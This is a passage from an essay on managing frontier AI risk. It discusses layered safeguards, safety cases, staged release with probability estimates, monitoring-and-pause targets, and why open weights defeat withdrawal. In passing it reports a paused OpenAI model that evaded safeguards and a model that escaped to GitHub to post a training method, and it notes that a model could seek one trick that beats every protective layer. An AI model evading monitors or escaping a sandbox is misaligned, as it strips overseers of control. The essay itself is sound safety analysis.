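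Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI assumes the training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, whereas outsiders expect a guarantee that it will not interfere with their systems. If a developer cannot give that guarantee and still train well, he considers that the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford it and paid for it. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can set an upper bound on the damage, which an average failure rate does not provide.

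By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. It had also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it now combines several layers of protection. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in 100 and their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a million. But if a single trick defeats all three once in 1,000 times, the combined rate is about one in 1,000. Independence is hard to establish when the adversary is a model that can look for such a trick.

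Safety cases also need a rule for when to renew them. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who head OpenAI, propose that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. They would define the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, but also use other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable than its safety case covers without passing the level that would require a new one.

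### Keeping options open

A developer who has used all these methods will still face possibilities to which nobody can assign a probability. Davidson's decision-makers hold money when they are in this position. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to release a system in stages, monitor it, and keep the ability to withdraw it.

Releasing an agent in stages allows the developer to stop after the first failure, which will probably come while few people are using the agent. It does not make that failure less likely. Suppose the agent has a clean record of 3,000 uses. With a flat prior, the chance that the next 300 uses are clean is 3,000/3,300, or 91 per cent. If the developer extends use by a tenth at a time, checking after each stage, it would take about 123 stages to reach 365 million uses. The chance that every stage is clean is about one in 120,000, the same as if the developer had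 released the agent to everyone at once.

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same from stage to stage. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) starts its analysis of autonomous vehicles from a similar model, in which mishaps are independent and equally probable on every demand. An AI agent's first customers may be unusually careful, and later ones may include fraudsters, so a developer should treat each large expansion partly as a new test.

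This approach worked for OpenAI's persistent model. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access, observed failures its tests had missed, and paused the model. It then built new tests from those failures, added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish, and restored limited access. In replays of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A few weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The evidence covers a short period and is one company's account of its own work, but OpenAI did not need to estimate the failure rate to learn from the failures and respond in time.

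Liquidity requires giving something up, just as people who hold cash forgo a return. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If the agent in the running example had the same targets, people could use it about 42,000 times in that hour. An hour's delay may be acceptable for misdirected emails but too long for an attack that spreads by itself.

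The comparison with money weakens when other people come to depend on the system, because the developer's ability to withdraw it can disappear, as the market for mortgage securities did in 2008. If hospitals have reorganised their work around an agent, switching it off may harm patients, so the developer may hesitate for longer than its plans assume. Holding money also mainly protects the holder, whereas a developer that keeps its options open may still expose others to risk at each stage of the experiment.

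Withdrawal cannot undo irreversible harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives special priority to risks of severe harm that would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which monitoring and a later pause cannot contain. Even the harmless escape to GitHub was not fully reversible. OpenAI quickly closed the model's post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If the post had contained a method of attack instead of a training method, its readers would still have known the method after OpenAI closed the post.

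The comparison fails completely if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer can then no longer withdraw the model. Other people can remove its safeguards or train it further. Methods that correct themselves after each error no longer help, because the developer neither sees the outcomes nor controls the limit. A payment cap at the bank would still work, since it does not depend on the model, but a sandbox or a classifier on the developer's own servers would not. Tests of the unmodified model cannot show that the harm will remain impossible or tolerable after strangers have modified it, so the developer needs a separate argument for this before publishing the weights.
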